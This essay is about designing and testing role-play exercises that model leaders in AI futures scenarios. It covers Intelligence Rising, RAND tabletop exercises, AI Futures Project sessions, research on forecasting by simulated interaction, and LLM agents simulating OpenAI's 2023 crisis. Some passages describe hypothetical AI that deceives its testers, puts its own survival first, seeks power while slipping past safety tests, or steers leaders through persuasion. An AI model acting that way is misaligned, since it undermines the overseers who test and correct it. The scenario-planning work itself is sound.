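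AI Futures Project invites readers to write their own branches from wherever they think *AI 2027* first goes wrong. To do that, readers must be able to find the assumption they reject, which may be buried in a single word. For example, saying that the head of OpenBrain "feigns" neutrality implies that he made up his mind before the committee heard the evidence. A clearer version would be: "We assume that the head of OpenBrain has already decided to keep using Agent-4. If he is undecided, the safety team may persuade him, and he could then persuade enough of the committee to reverse the vote."

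## Having people play the leaders

In a tabletop exercise, players decide what the leaders do, whereas the writer of a scenario decides for every leader. Players usually choose within minutes and without knowing what the others have planned. They may make choices that no writer would have thought of, but it can be hard to tell whether a choice reflects how the leader would act or the player's own motives. For example, someone playing a president may order a cyberattack in the third round because a real president might do so, or because the player is bored and wants to see what happens.

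Three programmes about advanced AI represent leaders differently. In Intelligence Rising, teams play whole governments and companies. In RAND's Day After AGI series, participants advise a president who never appears. AI Futures Project assigns each leader's role to one person.

### Teams that play governments and companies

Intelligence Rising began in 2017 as a loose role-play and became a structured game two years later. CSER lists five versions for different audiences, including an educational board game. In the usual online version, four teams play the American government, the Chinese government and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Most groups have eight to 12 people, so two or three people play each leader together.

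Each turn covers about two years. The teams negotiate, then each describes two actions in its own words, such as blockading Taiwan or hiring a rival's researchers, and decides which AI research to fund. They commit to these choices before seeing anyone else's, and can keep some of them secret. The facilitator then works out what happens, using dice and each team's scores for military strength, cyber power, political influence and money. With only two actions, a team always has to neglect something. For example, an American team worried about the next election, which comes every second turn, may have no action left for AI.

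The game usually ends when one or more teams finish building what the designers call radically transformative AI, meaning systems that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys such a system rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024. Companies usually raced each other, and stressed safety to governments while neglecting it in their own research. Teams tended to form national blocs, and in quite a few games the losing bloc attacked the leading one to stop it from deploying its system. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, at least one team usually broke it. Government teams mostly reacted to the most recent problem instead of preparing for the next one,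 so some players were still working on misinformation when companies were close to transformative AI.

The finding most relevant to Halden is that no team ever delayed deploying transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered a delay in almost every game and many players already worried about AI safety in real life. Some teams did pause earlier, before anyone had reached AGI, and those games often went better.

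The timing of the game's end may explain the difference. Teams often finish transformative AI on the last turn, so a team that waits gives up its chance of winning and never sees the benefit of waiting. A real chief executive who delays a launch is still running the company the following month. Organisers could test this by adding two turns after the first safe moment to deploy, without telling players in advance when the game will end.

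Several other findings partly reflect the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies outpace governments unless governments act early, and then observed that governments fall behind. Facilitators made American teams pass extra checks, representing opposition in Congress or the courts, before nationalising a company, and then found that nationalisation was easier in China. These rules may well be realistic, but the results can't confirm that. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported the race between companies as a warning from the game's developers. The warning is reasonable, but the rules also encouraged racing by giving each team its own victory conditions.

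The portrayals of the American and Chinese governments also need to be treated with care. Players came mostly from young, well-educated and affluent groups in Europe and North America. They were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones, though the facilitators doubt that this comfort made their portrayals accurate. Even American players found it hard to switch from a Democratic president to a Republican one after an election. In the game, such a switch repeatedly wrecks agreements, and China repeatedly behaves more consistently than the United States. These patterns are good evidence of what the players believed about Republicans and China, but much weaker evidence of how either would behave.

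Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The same three people designed the game, facilitated it and wrote up the results. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they compared notes between games, so their impressions are not independent. They had completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 games and relied largely on memory for the rest. They also say the game could not easily model Sam Altman's growing role at OpenAI. A "Microsoft" team has a budget and a research staff, but no partner company whose chief executive might act unexpectedly.

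Relying on memory is risky because a player's mistake can look like a leader's decision. In one online game, the United States led an agreement to stop most research on more powerful AI. Alphabet then openly began developing AGI. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, and the American president responded with nuclear weapons. The person playing Alphabet explained afterwards that they had wanted to do the research in secret but hadn't understood how secret actions worked. Without that explanation, an observer would have recorded that a reckless company provoked a war.

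### Advisers to an absent president

RAND's exercises are shorter and require less of the players. The facilitator plays the national security adviser, and everyone else sits on the Principals Committee. Imaginary staffs supply the options, and the committee recommends one to the president. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and the committee discusses it again. Nobody has to prepare, so RAND can repeat the same session with many groups.

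*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario. Smith and colleagues ran Robot Insurgency, the cyberattack scenario, four times. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of a third scenario, with 119 participants.

| Scenario | Crisis | Runs | What participants asked for |
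|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | China starts a crash programme to build AGI, then an American company claims to have built it and wants government support | 6 | Ways to check such claims; often, more capital and energy for American companies |
| Robot Insurgency | A cyberattack kills 26 people, and AI agents outside anyone's control turn out to be responsible | 4 | Fast identification of the attacker, ways to shut down selected machines, a private channel to China |
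| Viral Uplift | A virus designed by AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while others race to build similar weapons | 10 | Better biological surveillance and early warning |

RAND has also run this kind of exercise in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks.

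In Robot Insurgency, the participants' recommendations depended mainly on who they thought had launched the attack. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a confrontation around Taiwan, but if it was an AI agent, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the agent spread. They could not easily do both, so they looked for measures that would help in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres. An exercise that changed the president's personality but left the attacker unknown might therefore miss what mattered most to the decision.

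*Two Moonshots* came closer to showing a leader effect, because replacing one adviser with another could reverse the advice. Participants had the same information but disagreed about what to fear. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to counter its programme or speed up America's. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage in return for an understanding with China.

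RAND's players act on their own beliefs, which may differ from those of a real secretary of defence. The groups also varied widely in government experience. In Robot Insurgency, everyone in the fourth group was a current or former government official, compared with one of the 12 people in the third. Smith and colleagues don't separate the officials' recommendations from the analysts', so their report can't show whether that experience made a difference.

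This would be a serious problem if RAND wanted to forecast decisions, but RAND researcher Rich Girven says the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". A group can discover that the government has no plan for shutting down infected robots even if the real committee would have argued about it differently.

The format still leaves out the decision, because the committee only makes recommendations and nobody plays the president who has to accept or reject them. A version about Halden would end with the safety lead asking for a delay, as everyone expected, and would leave out Joan Petrie's answer.

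### One person for each leader

About a dozen people took part in the session of AI Futures Project's exercise that Adler attended, each playing a character with some influence over AI. A facilitator from the AI Futures Project team ran the session. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. The players were supposed to pursue their characters' goals, drawing on their own experience in fields such as AI and national security.

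When a different person plays each leader, the exercise can include conflicts within an organisation. In another session, a power struggle inside an American AI company made it important who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions given to an AI system before it starts work. A team playing the company as a single actor would have had no reason to consider these questions.

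A participant also plays the AI. Adler took this role in his session and rolled dice to determine the AI's values. The result was a system that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's if it had to choose. The dice stop the organisers from picking an AI that suits the ending they expect. Because the AI's values can differ between sessions, nobody should judge a leader by the ending alone. A president's decision to trust the AI after one ambiguous test might save the world in one session and doom it in the next.

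Adler points out that he is not a superintelligence, so the leaders in his session faced a weaker opponent than they might in reality. An exercise can also overstate the AI's abilities. In one session, AI systems became so persuasive that AI advisers steered every important leader, and a participant doubted that real systems would be as effective. If a facilitator assumes such strong persuasion, the AI player decides much of what the president does, and replacing the president will make little difference.

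### A cautious president and a cautious China

Two sessions of this exercise, as described by a participant in both, come close to an experiment that changes only the leaders. In one, the American administration was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the players expected a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, much as in Plan A. In the other session, China had the cautious and competent leaders, who would accept neither an AI catastrophe nor American dominance. The American companies, the safety community and Europe behaved roughly as the players expected them to in real life.

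Humans won easily in the session with the cautious president, because they managed to pause. The AI systems won easily in the session with the cautious Chinese leaders.

The participant explains this by what each side could expect without a deal. The United States has more computing power and more allies, so if talks fail, it will probably win the race, at some risk of losing control of the AI. Because China will probably lose, it gains from almost any agreement that gives it a share of the future when America proposes a pause. If China proposes the pause, it has little to offer an American government that isn't afraid of AI.

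Suppose, for example, that the president values complete American control of the future at 100 and thinks racing has a 90% chance of achieving it, so racing is worth 90. If China insists on a 30% share of control, a deal is worth 70, and the president turns it down. A more worried president thinks that even if America wins the race, there is a 50% chance that the AI will escape control. For this president racing is worth only 45, so the deal is much better.

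China's leaders can't change the president's estimate just by being worried. If they were frightened enough, they might settle for a 5% share, and the deal would then be worth 95 even to the first president. But the leaders in this session also refused to accept American dominance. They could not persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to support their proposal, because those countries were afraid to oppose the United States.

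Daniel Kokotajlo thought that China could have played more boldly and pushed for a deal earlier, although he agreed that its position was difficult. The result may therefore reflect how boldly the player acted as well as how cautious the leaders would be. The exercise also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to gain leverage. Starting two years earlier might have led to a different outcome with the same leaders.

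Chance could also explain the results. If the choice of leader made no difference and every session had a 50% chance of ending well, this exact pair of results would occur one time in four. A perfect split across three sessions of each kind would be much stronger evidence, because it would occur by chance only one time in 64. Real differences seldom produce a perfect split, though. If a cautious president raised the chance of a good ending from 40% to 80%, organisers would need roughly 25 sessions of each kind to be fairly confident of detecting the effect.

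The sessions differed in other ways too. The AI's goals were drawn at random, and in the session with the cautious Chinese leaders they included a strong desire for power, limited by some ethical rules. American safety tests missed this because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour. Missile strikes also destroyed much of the world's computing power. Different AI goals or missile targets could have changed the ending.

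There is also no matching session in which neither government was unusually cautious.

| | Ordinary Chinese leaders | Cautious, competent Chinese leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary American leaders | No matching session | AI systems won |
| Cautious, competent American leaders | Humans won | No matching session |

Without the top-left result, nobody can tell whether China's caution helped, because the AI systems might have won sooner had China been less cautious. The bottom-right result would show whether a cautious president still needs a cautious counterpart.

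The bargaining argument is more convincing than the two results because readers can check it without having attended either session, and can dispute its assumptions, such as America's lead in computing power. The sessions show how the bargaining might unfold and which details the argument omits, including Brazil's fear of the United States.

### Playing a leader realistically or playing one well

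Designers often confuse asking players to act as they expect the leader to act with asking them to act as well as anyone could in the leader's position. A player given the first instruction might have Petrie launch on Friday because she has never missed a launch date. Given the second, the same player might delay the launch, call the head of the rival company and offer to test both systems together.

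Realistic play helps to show what is likely to happen, while skilful play helps to show what is possible. If Petrie's best available choices still end in disaster, replacing her won't help much, and the designer should look at the race or the law. The session with the cautious Chinese leaders combined the two kinds of play, with skilful leaders in China facing realistic leaders elsewhere. This is a useful way to explore how much China could achieve by acting wisely, but the result is not a forecast of Chinese policy.

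Many games tell players both to act as the leader would and to play well. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for players of Intelligence Rising, asks them to "try to embody the character and act as they may act". The game also has victory conditions, which reward playing well. Role sheets for an AI-race game from a Contrary Research retreat include a "win condition" for each role. The American government wins by keeping its lead in AI, maintaining stability at home and stopping anyone else, including American AI companies, from gaining unchecked power. A player who thinks the real president doesn't care about the companies' power must choose between portraying the president accurately and trying to win.

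Players notice the conflict. In the online game in which China attacked Alphabet, one of the two people playing the United States admitted to switching between modelling a real administration and playing an altruist who had infiltrated the government. The person playing China had asked for the role because they expected the others to be kind people who cared about AI safety, and planned to outmanoeuvre them. That player was partly predicting the other players rather than the leaders they represented.

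The designer can prevent most of this by printing one instruction on each role sheet. After each decision, the facilitator can also ask realistic players how likely the real leader would be to do the same. An occasional answer of 10% is fine, but if most answers are that low, the player has stopped portraying the leader.

### Casting the exercise and writing the role sheets

The designer should start with the people who can change the decision before it takes effect. For Friday's launch, those are Petrie, the other four directors and perhaps President Whitcomb. The safety lead can't stop the launch but can leak the test results, so that role needs a player too. Halden's customers probably don't need to be played. In early versions of Intelligence Rising, teams without advanced AI research or the authority to govern it had little to do and rarely affected the outcome.

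A player who has no decision to make for a whole round is a sign that the cast is too large. If players keep asking the facilitator what an absent person would do, the cast is missing a role. The designer also has to choose whether one person or a team plays each role. Two people playing Petrie will explain their reasoning to each other, which helps the notetaker, but they may talk each other out of the impulsive decision that Petrie would have made alone.

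The role sheet then needs enough detail to guide decisions that the designer hasn't foreseen. Petrie's might look like this.

- Position: you founded Halden, run it and hold one of its five board seats.
- Powers: you can delay the launch on your own. Three directors can overrule you or dismiss you.
- Information: your testers think the system may be hiding something. They have no proof.
- Beliefs: you think there is a 5% chance that the system is dangerous. You expect your nearest rival to launch in eight weeks whatever you do.
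- Goals, in order: keep control of Halden, launch before the rival, avoid a public accident.
- Record: you have twice launched on the announced date after testers asked for more time.
- What would change your mind: proof that the system has lied to its testers, or a credible promise from the rival to wait.
- Instruction: act as you expect this person to act, even if you would choose differently.

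The beliefs on a player's sheet matter most. In Two Moonshots, participants' advice depended on how much of an advantage they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain, and how much time they thought remained. If the sheet omits such a belief, players will supply their own. A sign of this is that two players with the same sheet make opposite choices and give reasons that aren't on it.

A sheet can also be too prescriptive. If everyone who plays Petrie launches without discussion because the sheet makes any other choice absurd, the designer has already made the decision and has gained nothing by inviting players. The line about what would change her mind helps to prevent this. It also helps to prevent caricature, because a designer who can't think of anything that would make Petrie delay has probably written a villain.

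General rules of conduct for players belong on a separate page from the character description. In its brief for a US–China crisis simulation, the Hoover Institution (2023) told players to keep an open mind and be cooperative. This is sensible advice for participants, but someone playing a hostile leader could easily think it describes the character.

### Hidden goals and the power to overrule

Real leaders have aims that they don't share with their colleagues. Petrie might be secretly negotiating to sell Halden, and a delay would lose her the sale. Giving her this secret makes the exercise more realistic only if such secrets are reasonably common. If every leader in every session has one, players will spend their time looking for traitors instead of discussing the launch, which is the main sign that hidden goals have gone wrong. The opposite failure is a secret that never affects a decision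 and just gives the player more to remember.

The designer can roll a die to decide whether Petrie has a hidden goal, as AI Futures Project does to set the AI's values. Before the session, every player receives a sealed card. On a roll of one to four, Petrie's card tells her she has no hidden goal. On a five it gives her the secret sale, and on a six it gives her a private promise to Whitcomb to launch before China does. Because everyone has a card, the other players learn nothing from seeing her read hers. The odds also make explicit the designer's assumption that one company head in three has a hidden goal. A critic who thinks that is too many can change the odds and run the exercise again.

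The designer should also settle who can overrule whom before play starts. Suppose Petrie wants to launch, two directors object, and Whitcomb orders a halt. The facilitator needs to know whether the two directors can call an emergency meeting, and whether Halden can legally launch while its lawyers challenge Whitcomb's order. Facilitators of Intelligence Rising sometimes handled a government's attempt to take over a company in different ways, so the same decision by a president could have different consequences depending on who ran the game.

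Organisers can recognise this failure when the facilitator has to invent an important power during an argument, or when the most forceful person at the table wins a dispute that the law would have settled. They should write down the ruling and use it in every later session. If two rulings are equally plausible, it is worth running sessions with each. Petrie's personality may matter a great deal if Whitcomb's order takes a month to enforce, but hardly at all if it takes an hour.

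### Repeating the exercise and recording it

A single session can reveal an option the designer missed. To learn whether Petrie's character matters, organisers need several sessions with a patient Petrie and several with an impatient one. They should assign players to the two versions at random, so that cautious people don't all end up playing the patient Petrie. The AI's hidden values should be the same in each matched pair of sessions. New groups are better than repeat players, who already know what the AI is hiding.

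RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs to sharpen the discussion. This suits an exercise meant to collect ideas, but a comparison of leaders needs the same scenario every time. The results would also reflect the players rather than the leaders if confident people launched and nervous people delayed whichever version of Petrie they were playing.

The record should be detailed enough to show this. RAND assigns a dedicated notetaker to each session, which is better than relying on a busy facilitator's memory. For each important decision, the notetaker should write down the options the player considered, the choice, the reason and what would have changed it. Players should give their reasons before they learn the result, because those whose decisions led to catastrophe will tend to remember having had doubts.

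Players may speak more freely if nobody can quote them by name. The Hoover Institution promised not to attribute any comment or action to an individual. Organisers can keep a similar promise and still record which role made each decision, using a code for each person to show who has played more than once.

A useful record might show that four of six impatient Petries launched, that two delayed after the safety lead threatened to resign, and that the players thought the real company head would launch 80% of the time. Someone can check that 80% forecast when a real company head faces a similar decision. A record is poor if it reads like a short story, with a dramatic ending, and leaves out the choices that leaders rejected.

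## Testing whether role-play predicts real decisions

Most exercises about advanced AI portray events that have not happened, so researchers cannot check the players' decisions against real ones. They can instead test role-play on past conflicts, by disguising the parties and comparing the players' decisions with those of the real people. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher from New Zealand, and J. Scott Armstrong, of the Wharton School, carried out most of this work. In their method, which they call simulated interaction, people play the parties to a conflict and the researcher records their decision as the forecast.

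*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) begins with Contact Energy, an electricity company that wanted to know how generating companies would behave in a newly competitive market. Its executives played the managers of those companies in simulated trading, but ignored the results because they differed so much from what the executives believed. A Contact Energy manager later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future". But people seldom repeat stories about forecasts that failed, so a fair test has to count both successes and failures.

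### How the experiments worked

Green used six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a threatened strike by American football players and a steel company's investment decision. Each description stopped just before the decision, and every forecaster had to choose from the same list of three to six things the parties might have done.

Green compared three methods. Unaided judges, mostly students, read a description of the conflict and chose the most likely decision. Game theorists, who study how people should act when the best choice depends on what others do, did the same using their expertise. Green invited 558 and 21 took part. In the simulated interactions, each player read one role before reading about the conflict, put on a name badge and met the other players, usually for an hour or less. Each group's decision counted as one forecast, so 933 players produced 158 forecasts.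 The 290 judges produced 207 forecasts and the game theorists produced 99.

Other researchers suggested that game theorists might do better on different kinds of conflict. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added a grievance over one employee's pay, a takeover battle, and a dispute between Iraq and Syria over river water. Green dropped a case about a dangerous drug because nobody played the drug's consumers, who were one side of the conflict. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the remaining eight conflicts, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

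| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judges | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17 | 5 (60) | 6 (17) | 29 (14) |
| Football players' pay | 25 | 13 (38) | 29 (17) | 60 (10) |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 (68) | 23 (13) | 75 (12) |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 (34) | 0 (7) | 40 (10) |
| Steel investment | 33 | 35 (43) | 22 (18) | 59 (17) |
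| Employee's grievance | 25 | 35 (31) | 43 (7) | 60 (10) |
| River water dispute | 33 | 51 (35) | 75 (8) | 90 (10) |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 (45) | 50 (14) | 82 (22) |
| Average | 28 | 31 (354) | 31 (101) | 62 (105) |

The students playing roles were right twice as often as the game theorists, who did no better than students using their own judgement. Simulated interaction was more accurate than the game theorists in all eight conflicts, which would happen only one time in 256 if it were no more accurate than asking them. The result also surprised people with an interest in conflicts. Green asked 77 of them how often each group would be right, and their median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-players.

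A single group is still wrong almost four times in ten. Green got better forecasts by taking the most common decision among all the groups that played a conflict. That decision was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists' most common answer.

### Three boardroom decisions

The steel case, which Green called Zenith Investment, illustrates how the method works in a boardroom. Green based it on a television documentary about British Steel, whose managers had to decide whether to buy one new plant, two or none. A professor who had worked for one of the managers confirmed that the disguised description was accurate. Ten players formed a policy committee that included a chairman, a finance director and a chief planner. They could lobby each other before the chairman called the meeting, as real executives would.

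British Steel bought two plants, and ten of the 17 role-playing groups made the same decision. If the groups had chosen at random, ten or more would have matched the real decision only about 3 times in 100. Most of the game theorists expected British Steel's committee to buy no plants.

The takeover case was harder. In 2001, the managers of CenturyTel, an American telephone company, offered to sell their mobile business to a larger company, Alltel. Alltel declined, then offered to buy all of CenturyTel for 40% more than its share price. CenturyTel's board resisted, and Alltel appealed directly to outside shareholders. The players had to decide whether the companies would reach a deal and, if so, whose offer it would be based on. Alltel bought only the mobile business, much as CenturyTel had first proposed. Four of ten student groups got this right, and none of seven game theorists did. The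 students' result is weak evidence on its own, because ten groups choosing at random would get at least four right about one time in five.

The drug case that Green dropped is the closest to Halden's launch. In both cases, the people whom the product could harm are absent from the board meeting. Regulators wanted the antibiotic Panalba off the market, but the board of its maker, Upjohn, chose to fight to keep selling it. Only 34% of unaided judges predicted this, but 76% of the 83 groups playing the board made the same choice. People outside a boardroom may therefore underestimate how far its members will go to protect a product.

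This is a single case, and Armstrong wrote the description to make it obvious that the case was extreme. The game theorists also did slightly better than the players, getting 84% correct. Green's explanation is that assuming self-interest works well when nobody in the room represents the other side. A forecaster who assumed that Halden's board was self-interested might not need any players.

### Why imagining the role isn't enough

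Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, used nine conflicts to test the advice, often given to negotiators, to put themselves in the other person's shoes. They gave people descriptions of the parties' roles and asked them to work out what each party would want and how likely it was to get it. The forecasts of 103 students were 33% correct, and those of 27 naval postgraduate students, whom Green and Armstrong counted as experts, were 31% correct. Guessing would have given 28%. Forecasts from simulated interactions of the same conflicts were 60% correct.

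Green and Armstrong argue that one person can't think through several rounds of action and reaction between people with different aims. Suppose a forecaster tries to predict five moves in the dispute over Halden's launch: the safety lead objects, Petrie offers a compromise, the board splits, someone leaks the test results, and a customer threatens to leave. Even if the forecaster has an 80% chance of predicting each move, the chance of getting all five right is only 33%. In a role-play, each player only has to respond to what has just happened.

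Players' mistakes can also build up over five moves, so this argument depends on their responses being more lifelike than a forecaster's guesses. Green cites evidence from other researchers that makes this plausible. In one experiment, people learned whether they would represent the complainant or the defendant, then read the same legal case, and their estimates of a fair judgement favoured their own side. In another, "cost analysts" and "sales analysts" made different forecasts from identical figures. Someone who considers every role in turn may not develop these biases, although the real parties have them.

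The comparison between imagining roles and playing them is flawed because individuals made the role-thinking forecasts, whereas the simulated interactions produced group decisions. *Role Thinking* (2014), a blog review of the experiment, points out that some of the gain might come from discussion rather than from playing roles. Green and Armstrong assumed that groups would do little better than individuals at role thinking. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, gives some support for this, since collaboration did not appear to affect accuracy in his tests. A direct test would have groups discuss what each party will do without playing anyone.

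### Objections to the experiments

Eight conflicts is a small sample, and Green did not choose them at random. Researchers may be drawn to conflicts with surprising endings, which would make unaided judgement look worse than it is. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, checked for this by comparing easy cases with hard ones. Simulated interaction reduced errors by 48% in the three conflicts that unaided judges found easiest and by 50% in the three they found hardest. This is reassuring, but Armstrong was not a neutral reviewer, since he had supplied four of Green's first six conflicts and much of the data on them. He recommended that someone who believed in game theory repeat the study.

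It is also doubtful whether Green tested game theory at all. Five economics students read the game theorists' accounts of how they made their forecasts and rated their use of game theory at only 2.2 out of 10 on average. Green replied that the experts knew what he was testing, so if they didn't use the theory, they presumably thought it wouldn't help. The experiments are therefore better evidence about asking experts for a quick opinion than about the formal bargaining models that some forecasters build.

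The list of answers is a more serious problem for forecasting. It always included the real decision, or something close to it, and in six of the eight conflicts researchers had written the list after the conflict was over. Someone forecasting a live decision has to write the list without knowing the outcome. A list written on the day OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 might not have included his return within days.

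Green also tested whether forecasts that missed the exact answer would still have been useful. Five raters scored every option from 0 to 10 for how much it would have helped someone prepare for what happened. The players' choices averaged 6.6, the game theorists' 4.3 and random choices 4.1. The players' advantage therefore does not depend on counting only exact answers as correct, but all the options still came from the same lists.

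Participants may also recognise a conflict despite its disguise, so Green asked them whether they had, and excluded a game theorist who recognised the artists' protest. One player recognised the steel case, but she didn't remember the decision or discuss what she knew with her group. Nobody recognised any of the three later conflicts. A writer who knows how a conflict ended may emphasise the facts that led to that ending. All three methods used the same descriptions, so this can't easily explain why the players did better, but it may have made every method look more accurate than it would be on a live conflict.

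Green (2002) concluded in *Embroiled in a conflict* that none of his commentators' concerns threatened the case for preferring role-play. That seems right for conflicts like the ones he studied. But his experiments didn't test whether a person's character affects the forecast, which matters more for modelling leaders. Green recruited most players because they were available, not because they resembled anyone in the conflict, and he assigned many of them to roles at random. Their success suggests that the parties' positions and interests were often enough to predict the decision. He didn't compare a patient chairman with an impatient one, so nobody knows whether adding a personality to the role would have raised or lowered the 62% accuracy.

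Using real names also has drawbacks. The first version of the nurses' dispute named the actual negotiators, but Green disguised their identities after one participant refused to play a real person and left.

### Who should play?

Organisers often try to recruit former officials or executives, who are expensive and hard to schedule, but the evidence that they make forecasts more accurate is weak. In eight of the steel groups, Green gave the role of chairman to people who considered themselves natural leaders and the financial and planning roles to people good with numbers. Five of those eight groups (63%) matched the real decision, compared with five of the other nine (56%), a difference that a change in one group's result could have reversed.

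For the nurses' dispute, Green recruited ten people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators and professional mediators. They formed two groups, and neither reached an agreement in an hour and a half. When he asked how the dispute would have ended, both groups chose the correct answer, as did 16 of the 20 less experienced groups. Two experienced groups are far too few to show whether experience helps.

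Experience didn't help the game theorists either. Those with less than five years in the field were right 38% of the time, and the rest 29%.

Larger studies outside forecasting suggest that the answer depends on what the organisers want to learn. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, compared political elites with members of the public in 162 pairs of experimental results. Each result measured how much people's answers changed when researchers altered something, such as a fact in a story. The two groups usually responded similarly.

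Experienced leaders can bargain differently from students and the public. In *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (2014), LeVeck and colleagues studied 102 policy and business leaders with an average of 21 years' experience. The leaders played the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. They were more likely than students or the public to reject low offers, and the leaders with more experience demanded more.

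Students may therefore be adequate players if the organisers want to know whether a longer lead over its rival makes Halden more likely to delay. If the organisers want to know how likely Halden is to delay, they have more reason to recruit people who have run companies. These people can also tell the designer before play begins which options are missing from the list.

Organisers who can't assemble enough players could ask experts for structured analogies instead. The experts list past conflicts that resemble the current one, and the forecaster predicts from their outcomes. In Green's thesis, forecasts made this way were correct 45% of the time, compared with 62% for simulated interaction. The method may work less well for AI, because experts will struggle to find a past case in which a company suspected its own product of deceiving it.

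### Using the method on an AI company

Decisions about AI suit role-play in some respects. Avin and colleagues cite Armstrong's view that role-play works best when decision-makers are in conflict and large changes are likely. But the conflicts in the experiments were familiar ones. A student playing a nurse understands the value of a pay rise and the consequences of a strike, whereas nobody playing Petrie knows what a system that can deceive its testers will do next, and the players can't find out even in hours of realistic argument.

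The experiments also tested one decision at a time, usually one that the parties would settle fairly soon. A scenario covering ten years may depend on five such decisions in a row. If players had an independent 62% chance of getting each one right, they would get all five right only 9% of the time. The tests therefore support using role-play to forecast the next decision, but not a whole scenario.

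Halden's launch on Friday is a suitable case because it has a few people in direct conflict, a deadline and a short list of plausible outcomes. The designer should write the list before anyone plays, include "something else", and then run about ten groups. Suppose six launch on Friday, three delay and one releases the system only to a few customers. The forecast is a launch, but the other four results still matter because they can reveal a serious risk. Armstrong describes a royalty negotiation between a publisher and the academic institute whose journal it published. The most common forecast from both unaided judges and role-play was an agreement, but the contract ended. The judges had put the chance of that at 12%, compared with 42% from role-play.

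Researchers have rarely tested whether a leader's profile improves forecasts, but the same design could be used to do so. Before a real company head makes a decision, half the groups would receive a role sheet that includes the profile, and the other half a sheet that describes only the position. The organisers would repeat this for a few dozen decisions at different companies. If the groups with the profile were right no more often than the others, designers could leave profiles out of forecasting exercises.

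## Having language models play the leaders

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play every part in a simulated crisis and replay it a hundred times overnight, while organisers may need weeks to arrange ten sessions with human players. It can also imitate well-known people, because its training text includes their interviews and years of press coverage, but there is much less evidence that it makes the decisions they would make.

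### How a simulation works

The designer starts with a persona prompt, which specifies the person the model should imitate and what that person knows and wants. Petrie's prompt could be the role sheet a human player would get, perhaps with a scored profile of her speeches. Each character gets a separate prompt, and the combination of model, prompt and memory is called an agent.

Leaders need separate agents so that private information goes only into the prompt for the person who has it. Petrie's prompt can include a secret plan to sell Halden that the directors' prompts omit. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) instead prompts a single model to act as a think-tank analyst and make 15 decisions a round for five governments. This is quick, but the same model writes both a government's bluff and its rival's response.

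A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the software adds a record of earlier events to each new prompt. The designer sets the turn order. Petrie's agent can react to a leak if it moves after the safety lead's agent, but has to guess whether a leak is coming if both move at the same time.

An adjudicator then works out what happens, such as whether customers cancel their contracts after the leak. The adjudicator can be a person, a set of rules or another language model. Because models generate text partly at random, the same starting point can lead to different endings, so the designer runs the simulation many times to count how often each one occurs.

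### The removal and return of Sam Altman

The best-known simulation of AI company heads covers the five days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO* (Metz, 2023) describes what followed. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit in protest. The board appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, but soon replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, after she moved to rehire Altman. According to The Week's *OpenAI's Ctrl+Z on Sam Altman* (2023), OpenAI also considered merging with Anthropic under Dario Amodei.

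Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, hired Altman and Brockman, and Fortune (2023) credits it with helping to bring Altman back. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, said he regretted it. On 21 November, OpenAI announced a deal in principle to reinstate Altman and replace the board. Adam D'Angelo was the only old director who stayed.

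### Fable Studio's 20 runs

Johnson, Saatchi and colleagues (2024), in *Wargames*, describe how the entertainment company Fable Studio simulated these events. Agents representing the main participants, including Altman, Murati, Brockman, Sutskever and Amodei, moved around a virtual San Francisco. Each had a personality, some private information and the same broad goal: to control OpenAI or be in the best possible position after five days.

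Each agent in turn listed its options, compared them with its goal and past decisions, and chose one, such as phoning someone or forming an alliance. All of them could receive news at the start of a round. A language model adjudicated and named a winner after every round and at the end.

Altman returned in four of the 20 runs. The agents usually began by gathering information, built alliances around the third day and avoided direct confrontation. In the 15th run, the adjudicator declared Amodei the overall winner because he had spent the crisis recruiting OpenAI's staff.

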